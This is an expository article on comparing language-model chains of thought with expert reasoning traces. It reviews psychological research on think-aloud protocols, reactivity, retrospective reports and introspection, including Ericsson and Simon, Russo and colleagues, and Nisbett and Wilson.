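# Expert reasoning traces as a standard for judging model reasoning

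## What is a reasoning trace, and why compare models with experts?

A reasoning trace is a recorded sequence of intermediate steps between a problem and an answer. A person can produce one by talking while working. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, produces one when it writes out steps before its answer, and researchers call that text the model's chain of thought. Most tests of these models score only the answer, but some evaluators also want a process measure, which assesses how a person or model reached an answer rather than whether the answer is correct. One way to get such a measure is to compare the model's trace with a record of how an expert handled the same task. The expert reasoning, rationales or judgments used as the standard in this comparison are called an expert reference. Psychologists were debating whether records of human thinking can be trusted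 long before language models existed.

Take a small problem. A shop raises the price of a coat by 20 percent, then cuts the new price by 20 percent. Is the final price higher than the original, lower, or the same? Here is an invented accountant, thinking aloud:

> Up twenty, down twenty... call it a hundred. One twenty. Twenty percent of that, twenty-four... ninety-six. Lower.

And here is an invented chain of thought from a model:

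> The price changes twice, so the order of the changes matters. The most recent change has the larger effect on the final price. The most recent change is a cut. Therefore the final price is lower than the original.

Both answers are right, so both get full marks on a test that scores only answers. But the model's rule is false. If the shop cuts the price first and then raises it, 100 falls to 80, and adding 20 percent of 80 makes 96, the same as before. The model's rule predicts a price above 100. Anyone who reads the trace can foresee this mistake, which the answer "lower" doesn't reveal.

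Real models also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in small models trained on computer-generated school word problems. The problem generator records which quantities each step needs, so a program can check every step. On the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with an invalid trace. More than half of those invalid traces passed every check of form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. In one problem, for example, a step that totals the organs in a manatee would fail if it added the number of manatees per marsh instead of the number of salivary glands, even though both numbers are 21. The models had only 124 million parameters, so 31.6 percent is not an estimate for current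 commercial systems, but the result shows that the correctness of an answer and the validity of its derivation are separate things to measure.

Errors in a trace are an equally poor guide to whether the answer is correct. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) mapped how each step depended on earlier ones in traces from models that write long chains of thought. Of the erroneous steps, 14.4 percent fed into a wrong final answer, 6.0 percent served as premises for a correct one, and 79.6 percent fed into neither, often because the model had abandoned that approach. A grader who counts mistakes will therefore mostly count steps that did not feed into the final answer.

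Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, argue that training and evaluation reward outcomes without examining what produced them, and cannot tell reasoning from memorization. This is a reason to examine the process. The case for comparing it with a human's is less obvious, because some reasoning can be judged without a human reference. For school arithmetic, a checking program is better than any expert. *TRACE* (2026), which objects that accuracy scores treat reasoning as a black box, grades a chain of thought against Stephen Toulmin's account of the parts of an argument. But nobody has a list of the correct dependencies for a difficult diagnosis or a legal opinion, and a grader cannot use a general theory of argument to determine which symptom should have worried the doctor. For tasks like these, the obvious place to look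 for a standard is the reasoning of people who do them well.

### Ways to record human thinking

In a think-aloud, a person says their thoughts while doing a task, without explaining or justifying them. The result is fragmented. In *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, Ericsson and Simon (1998), the psychologists who wrote the standard account of the method, give the example of someone multiplying 24 by 36 in their head, who says things like "carry the 2," "fourteen" and "let's see." They recommend warm-up problems of this sort because people, especially students, start explaining themselves to the listener. They also acknowledge that the record is incomplete. To interpret it, an analyst first works out the different ways someone with the speaker's knowledge could have solved the problem.

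The method works with experts as long as the task requires their expertise. Ericsson and Simon describe how the chess researcher Adriaan de Groot gave strong players positions from unfamiliar games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. Later studies found that success at this task correlates closely with tournament skill, which is some evidence that the recordings contain the thinking that wins games.

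Cognitive task analysis is a family of interview and observation methods for identifying the cues, judgments and decisions behind skilled work. An interviewer might ask the accountant to recall a difficult audit and explain what made her suspicious, when, and what a trainee would have missed. The result is usually a description of how she handles a type of case, whereas a think-aloud records her thoughts as she works through a single case.

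Process tracing means inferring the course of thinking from data recorded during a task. Some authors include think-alouds, but the term is more useful when limited to non-verbal data, such as eye movements, the order in which someone looks up information, or the moves they make in a puzzle. These data don't depend on what a person can put into words, but they capture little of what the person was thinking. An eye tracker could show that the accountant looked back at the first percentage, but not the imaginary hundred she used to do the sum.

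Two other kinds of record often get mixed up with these. A retrospective report is an account of one's thinking given after the task is finished, so it depends on memory, and the question asked makes a large difference. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, imagine asking people whether they used subgoals to solve a problem. A plain yes proves little, since a person could say yes without remembering anything about the solution. Someone who at once names particular subgoals, ones that fit the problem and the other evidence, is much harder to explain away. A written rationale, meanwhile, is a text that someone composes to justify an answer to a reader, like the worked solution in a textbook. It leaves out dead ends on purpose, and its author may never have thought in that order at all. (The model's chain of thought about the coat is an odd mixture: it comes before the answer,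 as a think-aloud does, but with its full sentences and its "therefore" it reads like a rationale.)

### How a record can mislead

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, separate two ways in which a verbal record can be invalid. One is reactivity, a change in thinking or performance caused by reporting or being measured. For example, the accountant might work through a sum while being recorded when she would otherwise have recognized a familiar puzzle and answered at once. Reactivity often only slows people down, which seldom matters, but it matters a good deal if it changes how they solve the problem.

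The other concerns veridicality, the degree to which a report matches the thinking that took place. An error of omission leaves out a thought that occurred. The accountant presumably had a reason for choosing a hundred, for instance, but she never mentions it. An error of invention (Russo and colleagues say "commission") adds a thought that did not occur, as when she says the next day that she multiplied 1.2 by 0.8. Russo and colleagues regard inventions as usually more serious, because an analyst will treat them as genuine. Both errors also distort a comparison with a model. A model that writes out steps missing from the expert's record will look long-winded, and it may lose marks for skipping an invented step that the expert never took.

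A record can fail on one count and pass on the other. The accountant with the microphone may report her sum perfectly, even though she would not otherwise have done that sum. Ericsson and Simon hold that plain thinking aloud, unlike explaining, does not change the sequence of thoughts, a claim that Russo and colleagues tested. Such tests are difficult because nobody has a perfect record of thinking to check the report against. Researchers can look for reactivity indirectly, by comparing the accuracy and speed of people who think aloud with those of people who work in silence. They have no such comparison for veridicality, which Russo and colleagues call nearly impossible to test in a think-aloud without a second source of data from the same moments.

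### What a comparison is supposed to show

How much this matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. There are at least three possibilities: that the model reasons well, that it reasons as people do, and that it reached its answer for acceptable reasons. People easily confuse these claims, but a human record that is ideal for testing one can be nearly useless for testing another.

"The model reasons well" is a claim about quality. It means that the model's steps are correct and are enough to reach the answer. To support this claim, the human trace has to contain good reasoning, come from someone who has shown that they can do this kind of task, and be complete enough for a grader to find the steps that matter. It does not have to be veridical. Even if the accountant invented her later story about 1.2 times 0.8, it is still a better standard than what she muttered at the time, because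 it shows in one line why the order of the changes makes no difference. Reactivity does little harm here either. Ericsson and Simon report that when explaining changes people's performance, it mostly improves it, which suits an evaluator who wants an example of good reasoning.

The claim that a model reasons as people do is a claim in psychology, so testing it requires accurate records of people's thinking rather than polished rationales. The recording must not have altered the thinking, and the mistakes should stay in. The traces should also come from many people, since one person's route may be peculiar to that person. (If the claim is about experts, the traces must come from experts working on tasks that call on their expertise.) Li and colleagues make this kind of psychological comparison between 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 human think-alouds.

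*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* explains why matching answers is not enough for this purpose: rival programs can produce the same behavior, so the evidence that decides between them has to concern the states between input and output. An archived email discussion, *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, gives the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's terms for the difference. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also match at the level of the program. Comparing traces is meant to test for something like strong equivalence, but a match shows only that the two texts are alike unless both reflect the processing behind them.

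"The model reached its answer for acceptable reasons" is a claim about what determined the answer in a particular case, which is probably what a patient or a loan applicant cares about most. Even if the model's chain of thought had matched the accountant's word for word, the model might have answered "lower" because it had met this puzzle many times in training and the wording alone was enough to produce the answer. Human records can show which considerations experts accept as grounds for an answer and which they would reject, but not which ones determined the model's answer. The records should come from several experts, who may well disagree. It doesn't much matter whether those considerations moved the experts at the time, provided that the experts would stand by them.

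The other half is faithfulness, the degree to which a model's chain of thought reflects what determined its answer. Human records provide no evidence about this, so an evaluator has to experiment on the model, for example by changing part of the problem to see whether the answer changes accordingly. Even a perfect check of every step would not establish faithfulness. When Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces taken from unrelated problems, the models still got 82 percent of familiar-length problems right (mostly the short ones) without ever producing a valid trace, so those answers came from something other than the written derivation. But Puduppully and colleagues caution that their experiments do not measure faithfulness, and that an invalid trace does not rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

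### From introspection to simulation

Many psychologists distrusted verbal reports for much of the twentieth century. Early experimental psychologists relied on introspection, in which trained observers described their own conscious experience, often by breaking it down into elementary sensations. The method could not settle questions such as whether thought can occur without sensory images, because each side could only cite its own observers' reports. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, complained that when a finding failed to replicate, psychologists blamed the observer's training, whereas a physicist or a chemist would have blamed the experimental conditions. He wanted psychology to drop introspection and study behavior. Costall (2006), in *‘Introspectionism’ and the mythical origins of scientific psychology*, disputes the textbook account in which behaviorism defeated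 introspection and the cognitive revolution then defeated behaviorism. The distrust of introspection spread to very different kinds of verbal report. Ericsson and Simon objected in 1980 that critics were condemning think-alouds along with classical introspection, although a person who mumbles "carry the 2" is not analyzing their consciousness.

The think-aloud gained its standing largely through Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who began writing computer programs that solve problems in the 1950s. Their Logic Theorist, written with J. C. Shaw, showed that a program could find proofs in symbolic logic by searching selectively through possible steps. But Simon and Newell insisted in their 1971 article *Human Problem Solving* that such a program explains human thinking only to the extent that its processes are the same as the human ones. To check for a match, they needed records of people solving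 problems, and Ohlsson (2012) describes the method they arrived at in *The Problems with Problem Solving*. The analyst reads a think-aloud for the concepts and possible moves that the person has in mind, then translates the utterances into a path from one state of the problem to the next. The analyst then works out rules that would have picked each move, turns them into a program, runs it, and compares its behavior with the person's. Waterman and Newell (1971) even tried to automate the analysis in *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence*. By the early 1990s the approach was in decline, in part, Ohlsson argues, because it offered no systematic way to combine results across people. Language models can now process such transcripts in bulk, and *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) credits them with a revival of interest. Newell and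 Simon kept adjusting their programs to fit the human record and ruled out anything that people cannot do, such as very rapid arithmetic, but an evaluator today starts with a finished model that was built without such a rule.

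## Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

Newell and Simon could fit programs to recordings of people thinking aloud only if talking left the problem solving more or less unchanged. In 1980 Ericsson and Simon proposed a theory of when this should be the case. They argued that a psychologist who records speech needs at least a rudimentary understanding of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs one of how a balance works.

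### What a person can put into words

The theory divides memory into two stores. Long-term memory is vast, but retrieving something from it takes time. Short-term memory holds what a person is attending to and has room for only a few familiar items, perhaps four. Whatever people report about their thinking has to come from one of these stores. People who talk while working draw on short-term memory, where the material is fresh, while those who talk afterwards have to retrieve most of it from long-term memory, which kept only part.

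A think-aloud can include only what is in the person's short-term memory, which limits its detail. Someone adding 3 and 4 has the two numbers, the intention to add and the answer in short-term memory, but no steps leading to the 7, because they recalled it rather than working it out. Multiplying 17 by 45 gives them much more to report, such as the carried 3, the intermediate 315 and the final 765. Ericsson and Simon expect speech to capture steps that last a second or two, and nothing finer. With practice, even some of those steps disappear. Ericsson and Simon compare a well-practiced skill to compiled computer code, which typically runs about ten times faster but no longer exposes its intermediate results.

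In this theory, whether talking changes the thinking depends on how much work it takes to put the thought into words. At level 1 the thought is already verbal, like a running total, and the person just says it. At level 2 it is in some other form, such as an image of a puzzle piece turning, and the person has to find words for it. At level 3 the person does something more to the thought before speaking, such as explaining it, giving a motive for it, or filtering it. Drivers filter their thoughts, for example, when a researcher asks them to report every traffic hazard they notice.

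The predictions follow from what each level adds to short-term memory. At level 1, saying a number that is already there as a word adds nothing new, so people should go through the same steps, get the same answers and take no longer. At level 2, finding words for an image takes time and some effort, so people should slow down and may leave things out when the task gets demanding, but their steps and answers should stay largely the same. At level 3, giving an explanation often requires material that the person would not otherwise have looked for. For example, a chess player who has to justify a move must find a reason. That reason is then in short-term memory, and the next thought may start from it, so both the steps and the answers can change.

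The theory makes an exception at level 3, where explaining should have little effect if the person would have thought of the reasons anyway. This exception makes the theory harder to test. Ericsson and Simon suggest that how much talking changes performance can be a clue to how people do the task. That is reasonable once the theory is well established, but a researcher who finds that talking changed performance on a supposedly safe task can also keep the theory by deciding that the task wasn't safe after all. For a fair test, researchers need to make a prediction for each task before they see the results.

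### Keeping people from explaining

Most practical advice is about keeping people at levels 1 and 2. *What Is Going Through Your Mind?*, a paper on the method's use in cross-cultural psychology, describes telling participants not to interpret or analyze their thinking.

People need practice at thinking aloud. Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013), in *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, copied Ericsson and Simon's instructions and gave their participants four warm-up tasks: multiply 11 by 12, work out how many windows a friend's home has, name 20 animals, and take apart and reassemble a pen. The window task is practice for level 2, since most people will have to picture the house. When a participant fell silent, the experimenter said "keep talking." That reminder doesn't call for any particular content, whereas answering "why did you do that?" requires a level 3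 report.

Even a neutral reminder to keep talking can change the thinking. Russo and colleagues said "Please tell me what you are thinking" after a few seconds of silence, which they needed to do only about once in 50 problems. They recommend more training beforehand and as few reminders as possible, because a gap in the record does less damage than a change in the thinking.

Many people who say they use think-alouds don't follow these rules. Evaluators testing websites and other software often ask users how they feel and why they do what they do. Hertzum and Holmegaard note that practitioners tend to accept the resulting changes in behavior for the sake of the extra information, which may be sensible when the goal is to improve a website. A reader therefore needs the exact instructions and prompts to tell whether experts whose traces are labeled "think-aloud" were thinking aloud in Ericsson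 and Simon's sense.

### Pooling the experiments

The evidence that Ericsson and Simon had in 1980 mostly fitted their predictions. In an experiment by Karpf (1973), participants saw pairs of letters that varied in eight ways, such as size, color and the shape of the border, and had to discover which feature identified the correct letter. Forty people thought aloud during the main problems and 20 worked in silence. Both groups solved about the same number, but the people who thought aloud took about 50 percent longer. This is the level 2 pattern, which makes sense if people took in the letters as pictures.

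Experiments on explaining came out differently, again as predicted. Gagné and Smith (1962) used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks from one peg to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. People who had to state a reason for each move found shorter solutions, and later did better on a harder version of the puzzle. To test whether the reasons or the talking helped, Wilder and Harvey (1971) added a group who had to think of a reason for each move but keep it to themselves. This group did as well as the one that spoke, and both needed fewer moves than people with no such instruction. So in this puzzle, at least, searching for reasons changed the thinking, whether or not people said them aloud.

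Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011) combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* Each study compared people who reported their thoughts with people who did the same task in silence. The correlation between thinking aloud and performance was r = -.03, so thinking aloud accounted for less than a tenth of one percent of the variation in performance. People who had to explain themselves did better than silent people. Both kinds of reporting tended to slow people down.

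By Hertzum and Holmegaard's account, 47 of the studies concerned thinking aloud and 27 concerned explaining. Twelve of the 47 imposed time limits, and talking made no more difference in those than in the other 35. (The limits may simply have been generous. If talking slows people down, a tight enough deadline must eventually cost them something.)

This is strong support for the distinction between thinking aloud and explaining, and anyone who rejects think-alouds outright has to account for it. But explaining helps only on average. Dickson, McLennan and Omodei (2000), whose experiment Hertzum and Holmegaard describe, had people fight a simulated forest fire. Those who gave reasons for their actions did worse than those who said nothing. People who merely thought aloud fell between the two groups, and their results did not differ reliably from either. Unlike a puzzle with disks on pegs, a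 fire keeps changing while the person thinks of a reason.

### Four tasks and 24 students

The most direct challenge to the theory came from Russo and colleagues, well before the meta-analysis. They were suspicious that so few researchers had reported reactivity. Many of the experiments had been small, some measured only accuracy or only time, and a researcher who found that talking changed the results might well have dropped the method and never published. So they designed an experiment to look for reactivity, using tasks that seemed to range from low to high risk of it.

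The researchers chose four tasks. In the anagram task, participants rearranged five letters into a word (GORRI makes "rigor"). In the gambles task, they picked the bet with the higher expected payoff. Given a .32 chance of $6.90 and a .54 chance of $4.30, for instance, they should multiply each chance by its payoff, get about $2.21 and $2.32, and pick the second bet. In the addition task, they added three three-digit numbers in their heads, column by column from the right, while an eye tracker checked that nobody went back to an earlier column. The last task was Raven's matrices, an intelligence test in which each problem is a grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker finds the pattern and chooses the missing piece.

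After a full session practicing the methods, each of the 24 students did all four tasks, one per session, reporting in a different way each time. They worked in silence in one session and thought aloud in another. In the other two, they solved each problem silently and described their thoughts straight afterwards. The table compares the results for thinking aloud with those expected from the theory.

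| Task | Expected risk to accuracy | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Average seconds per correct answer, silent and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles | None: the numbers are easy to say | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 and 41.2 |
| Anagrams | None: the letters are easy to say | No reliable change | 14.2 and 20.4 |
| Mental addition | Some: the task fills short-term memory | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 and 15.9 (not reliable) |
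| Raven's matrices | Some: the figures need translating into words | No reliable change | 35.8 and 38.4 (not reliable) |

The gambles contradict the theory most clearly. Participants had proper instructions and easily spoken material, and talking still made them much more accurate. Raven's matrices also went against expectations, because talking looked likely to cause problems there and didn't. That is weaker evidence against the theory, because at level 2 Ericsson and Simon expect slower work more than different answers. The addition result hardly counts against the theory. Russo and colleagues call it unpredicted in their conclusion, but earlier in the article they quote Ericsson and Simon's warning that talking can disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory. That warning covers the addition task, where people had to remember two column totals while speaking.

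The times are also a problem for the theory, at least in its strict form. If the letters of an anagram are already verbal, saying them should take no extra time, but the anagrams took 44 percent longer when people thought aloud.

Each participant did a given task under only one condition, so the comparison for gambles is between six people who thought aloud and six others who worked in silence. Each person solved 45 problems, making 270 per group, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants. But with only six people in a group, a couple of unusually careful multipliers could have affected the result. Russo and colleagues wanted a replication because their results went against most of the literature.

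They also offer some possible causes, which they call speculative. For the gambles, they suspect motivation. Multiplying probabilities by payoffs in one's head is tedious, and a silent participant can save effort by estimating. Someone whose mistakes are being recorded has a reason to calculate properly. If so, even a truthful recording would show careful multiplication that the person doesn't normally do. An evaluator who treated it as evidence of how people normally choose between bets would then mark a model down for estimating, although people also estimate when they aren't thinking aloud.

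The reports participants gave afterwards had different faults. Russo and colleagues coded 448 reports and counted the statements in each. When participants reported afterwards with only their own answer in front of them, they made 4.6 statements per Raven's problem, compared with 17.7 while thinking aloud. For addition, they made 7.6, compared with 10.1. In both tasks with a fixed procedure, addition and gambles, they left out more of the early steps than the late ones, which looks like ordinary forgetting.

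When participants could see the original problem again, however, they made 13.3 statements per addition problem, more than people made while doing the sums. Russo and colleagues suspect that participants reconstructed the steps from the numbers in front of them. People who were struggling to add and talk at once may also have left steps out, which would make the later reports more complete. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and only three people did the addition problems in this condition.

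Staying silent and reporting only at the end could also change people's thinking. Accuracy shifted in several of these conditions, mostly in the same direction as for thinking aloud. Participants knew they would have to give a report, so they may have worked more carefully or tried to memorize something to say.

A longer delay doesn't seem to be the main problem with accounts given afterwards. Whitehead, Taylor and Polman (2015), in *Examination of the suitability of collecting in event cognitive processes*, had experienced golfers talk through six holes and then interviewed them ten minutes, one day and two days later. Only 38 to 41 percent of the factors the golfers said influenced their decisions matched between the course and the interviews. The golfers were explaining their decisions as they played, so the recordings on the course were level 3 reports and not a neutral standard for judging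 the interviews.

### Faces, insight and golf

The most cited case against thinking aloud involves faces. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990) showed people a face and had some of them describe it from memory. Those who described it were worse at recognizing it later, an effect the researchers named verbal overshadowing. According to the summary in *Reactivity effects of concurrent verbalisation during a graph comprehension task* (Ali and Peebles, 2013), describing the face draws attention to what is easy to put into words, such as a big nose, and away from what is not, such as how the features fit together.

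The finding is less relevant to think-alouds than its fame suggests. Participants had to describe each feature of a face in as much detail as possible for five minutes, rather than voice their thoughts while recognizing it. Ericsson and Simon don't count prescribed descriptions like this as thinking aloud. Describing doesn't always harm recognition, either. In an experiment by Freund that Ericsson and Simon cite, people who described a scene while looking at it recognized it better later. But overshadowing may still matter where experts rely on looking. A specialist who can tell at a glance that a scan is abnormal may have little to say about how they can tell, and asking for detail could lead them to focus on the features that have names.

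Researchers have tested a related idea on insight problems, which are closer to reasoning. In these problems, the obvious way of seeing the situation leads nowhere, and the solver has to find another. Some psychologists think this change happens largely outside awareness, so talking might interfere with it. Others think people solve insight problems through the same conscious steps as any other problem, so talking should be harmless. Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks (1993) found that talking impaired performance on insight problems but not on other problems, whereas Fleck and Weisberg, following a version of Ericsson and Simon's procedure, found no impairment.

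Gilhooly, Fioratou and Henretty (2010) probably come closest to explaining the disagreement. They separately varied whether a problem needed insight and whether it was spatial or verbal, two factors that earlier experiments had often mixed together. Insight made no significant difference to the effect of talking, but spatial content did. People who talked solved fewer spatial problems than people who worked in silence, but not fewer verbal ones. Hertzum and Holmegaard point out that this conflicts with Ericsson and Simon's view of level 2, in which putting a spatial thought into words takes time but doesn't reduce the number of correct answers.

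*Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* (Macchi, Poli and Caravona, 2025) reports the most dramatic differences. Half of the 120 students got an insight problem, in which they had to move one line of a five-line deer so that it looked in another direction. The other half had to replace letters with numbers to make a correct sum. In each half, 30 students thought aloud and 30 kept silent. Within ten minutes, 57 percent of the silent students solved the deer problem, compared with 13 percent of those who thought aloud. The reverse happened with the sum, which 80 percent of the students who thought aloud solved, compared with 30 percent of the silent students.

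Macchi and colleagues take this as evidence that insight depends on unconscious analysis, which forced talking interrupts. But they also told the students to explain the procedure they were following, and reminded them after 15 seconds of silence. That is arguably level 3, where Ericsson and Simon expect thinking to change. The experiment also used only one problem of each type, so the difference may come from details of the problems, such as the deer made of lines, rather than from insight. The experiment is better evidence about a common way of collecting think-alouds than about the theory. Asking people to explain as well as think aloud can apparently make performance much worse on one problem and much better on another.

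Ali and Peebles used graphs because they wanted a task where the information is visible and easy to name. Sixty psychology students interpreted six line graphs with three variables each, such as one showing how maize yield depends on plant density and nitrogen. One group thought aloud, and another studied each graph in silence and then said what it meant. The silent group got more of the graphs right. They may have done better because they had time to compose an answer, so a third group thought aloud and then gave a summary. A fourth thought aloud alone in the room, in case the experimenter's presence had lowered scores. Both of these groups scored much closer to the first think-aloud group than to the silent one, which suggests that the talking itself lowered scores. The result needs repeating because each group had only 15 students and the follow-up tests are unclearly reported, but the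 instructions did ask for thoughts without explanations.

Thinking aloud can also help older adults a great deal. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to Gain Eleven IQ Points in Ten Minutes*, found that older adults scored 0.73 standard deviations higher on Raven's matrices when they thought aloud. The gain was 0.92 in a second experiment, which had 30 participants with an average age of 73. IQ scales usually set a standard deviation at 15 points, so the smaller gain equals about eleven points, the figure in the title.

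Younger adults showed no such gain, which agrees with Russo and colleagues' result for students. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) reports that the older participants didn't improve on other tasks such as mental multiplication. Fox and Charness checked whether talking had helped these participants shut out irrelevant information and found no sign that it had. Much earlier work by Sokolov, which Ericsson and Simon discuss, suggests one possible explanation for the gain. People tend to solve the easy matrices by eye but name features on the hard ones, and naming may make them notice something they had overlooked. Nobody has shown that this happened here. If it did, translating pictures into words did more than slow people down, contrary to the theory's account of level 2.

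Skilled movement raises the opposite worry. Beginners control an action step by step, while experts perform it as a single unit. Some sports psychologists believe that experts who attend to the steps break up that unit and perform worse. Whitehead and colleagues therefore expected skilled golfers to putt worse if they had to explain their putting. They had 30 skilled golfers and 30 novices attempt 30 putts each from three meters, either in silence, thinking aloud, or thinking aloud with explanations.

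The silent golfers holed 6.55 putts on average, those who thought aloud 9.45, and those who also explained 9.25. The difference was not statistically significant (p = .08), and it went the same way for skilled golfers and novices. Whitehead and colleagues conclude that talking does not impair putting, which seems fair. But the result does not show that talking makes no difference, since the golfers who talked holed over 40 percent more putts. With only ten golfers in each combination of skill and condition, the experiment was too small to settle the question. More importantly, the golfers were told to stop talking during the stroke, which was the moment the worry was about. The experiment therefore tested only talking while planning a putt and while reviewing it.

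### What an average can hide

The average effect of thinking aloud can be close to zero even when it changes performance on individual tasks, because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. In Macchi and colleagues' experiment, 57 percent of the students who worked in silence solved one problem, compared with 13 percent of those who talked. On the other problem, the figures were 30 and 80 percent. Averaged across both problems, they were 43.5 percent for silence and 46.5 percent for talking. That three-point difference is well within chance for groups of this size, so someone who saw only the pooled figures might reasonably conclude that talking doesn't affect performance, when it affected performance on both problems. Russo and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. Across their four tasks together, thinking aloud had no significant effect on accuracy, because the gain on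 gambles and the loss on addition nearly cancelled.

Opposite effects on different people doing the same task can also cancel out in the average. Double and Birney describe their own experiments in which participants rated their confidence in each answer after giving it, a much smaller interruption than thinking aloud. Among older adults working on Raven's matrices, giving the ratings helped those who were confident in their reasoning and hurt those who were not, even after allowing for how well they reasoned to begin with. Comparing only the group averages could easily have missed this difference. A later experiment traced part of the effect to the word "confident" in the question.

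The average in the meta-analysis is still good evidence that thinking aloud does not generally make people better or worse at the kinds of task psychologists have studied, mostly mental puzzles and exercises. It is much weaker evidence about a particular expert task that nobody has tested, say reading an X-ray or choosing a drug dose. The safest course, which Russo and colleagues recommend, is to include a group that does the same task silently. This can be expensive for expert traces, since it roughly doubles the number of experts needed and half of them will produce no trace.

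Even then, matching accuracy would not show that the two groups thought in the same way. The accountant who works through the coat puzzle only because a microphone is on still answers "lower," and on such an easy problem she might not take noticeably longer. Russo and colleagues concede that their test would not detect such a change.

Ericsson and Simon describe a study by Baranowski in which clinical psychologists apparently made judgments differently when they had to explain them. The psychologists judged two series of profiles, and during the second, one group had to talk about their judgments and answer questions whenever a profile seemed to need more explanation. Baranowski then fitted formulas that predicted the judgments from the information in the profiles. The formulas fitted equally well whether or not the psychologists had talked. But for those who had talked, a formula fitted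 to one series predicted their judgments in the other less well, apparently because they had started to give different weights to the same information. They also took two or three times as long. Ericsson and Simon's theory can accommodate these results because the experimenter asked for explanations, but a test that looked only at how well the formulas fitted would have missed the change in weights.

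Thinking aloud can also change how people work when they are interrupted. Hertzum and Holmegaard had 32 people break four-digit codes, as in the game Mastermind, while small matching tasks interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds. People who were thinking aloud took longer to respond to the interruptions. Talking also affected how many codes they broke, how long they took and how their eyes moved, but these effects varied with whether a sound, a visual signal or both announced the interruption. A deadline of 25 seconds per guess did not alter the effect of talking. Hospital staff and managers seldom work on one task at a time in a quiet room, as people do in most laboratory studies.

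A better check compares the steps people take on the way to an answer. Newell and Simon compared seven people who thought aloud while working on two logic problems with 64 people at Yale who had worked on the same problems in silence. Everyone's attempted steps were recorded, including the dead ends, so they could compare the searches as well as the solutions. The two groups explored the same parts of the problem about equally often. The think-aloud group was small, and different investigators ran the two groups, but this comes closer than equal scores to showing that both groups thought the same way.

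Ericsson made a similar comparison with the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles into order. Players who talked reached the same subgoals as silent players, and their searches had the same structure, but they made more moves on the first several puzzles. Ericsson and Simon took this as a sign that the silent players were planning further ahead. They could not tell whether talking caused the difference, because the silent players typed their moves into a computer while the others told them to an experimenter, and a typed move may have felt harder to take back. In the 8-puzzle, researchers can at least compare every move. A doctor who silently reads a case description and names a disease leaves no such record of steps, so a silent group of doctors could show only whether talking had changed the diagnosis or the time it took.

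## Can people report how they reached a judgment?

A researcher who has no recording of a doctor's thinking can still ask the doctor afterwards how they reached the diagnosis, and most people answer such questions fluently. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that the answers don't come from observing one's own thinking. Their argument has four steps:

1. People often overlook something that influenced their judgment, even when they noticed it at the time and know what they decided.
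2. They name other influences, which sound plausible but made no difference.
3. Outsiders who have only read a description of the situation name much the same influences, although they can't have observed anyone's thinking.
4. People who explain their own judgments are therefore probably doing what the outsiders do, which is applying a theory about what usually causes such judgments.

An explanation of this kind can still be right. If a stranger hits a man and leaves, the man will correctly say why he dislikes the stranger, but so could anyone who heard the story.

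### Stockings and strings

The best-known experiment was partly an accident, as Nisbett and Wilson had been trying and failing to manipulate the smell of clothes on display. They asked 52 passersby, in what they presented as a consumer survey, to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and explain their choice. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried look.

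The shoppers may have understood their own thinking better than this suggests. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people usually examine such items one at a time from left to right. Suppose a shopper prefers each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before. Because the pairs are identical, she ends up with the one on the right. She compared quality throughout, so "quality" is an honest account of her reasoning, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which she examined the pairs. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

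They conclude that the interviewer asked about the wrong thing. A fair test of awareness has to ask about the information the person used to decide. It should also come soon after the decision, give the person good cues for remembering, and not push them toward answers that merely sound sensible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article about the stocking experiment, makes a related objection. It argues that skeptics expect introspection to reveal the causes of a decision process, when its proper object is the process itself, and that they also count reasoning about a choice, or remembering it, as introspection.

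These replies show that an explanation can contain a true description of someone's thinking and still be wrong. The chosen stockings were no better than the others, and if the interviewer had rearranged them, the shoppers would presumably have praised a different pair. Nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the pairs one after another, so the rule that Newell and Shanks describe is only a possible account of what the shoppers did.

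An older experiment by Maier (1931), which Nisbett and Wilson also use, is closer to reasoning. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people got stuck, Maier wandered around the room and casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they got the idea, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Even after persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord.

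Some participants had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found useless. All of them said that this hint had helped them and that the moving cord had not. A twirling weight looks more like the solution than a moving cord does, so they may have picked the more plausible cause. If so, the people who correctly named the moving cord may have been guessing too. This is only one puzzle, though, and Nisbett and Wilson concede that people may find spatial reasoning especially hard to put into words.

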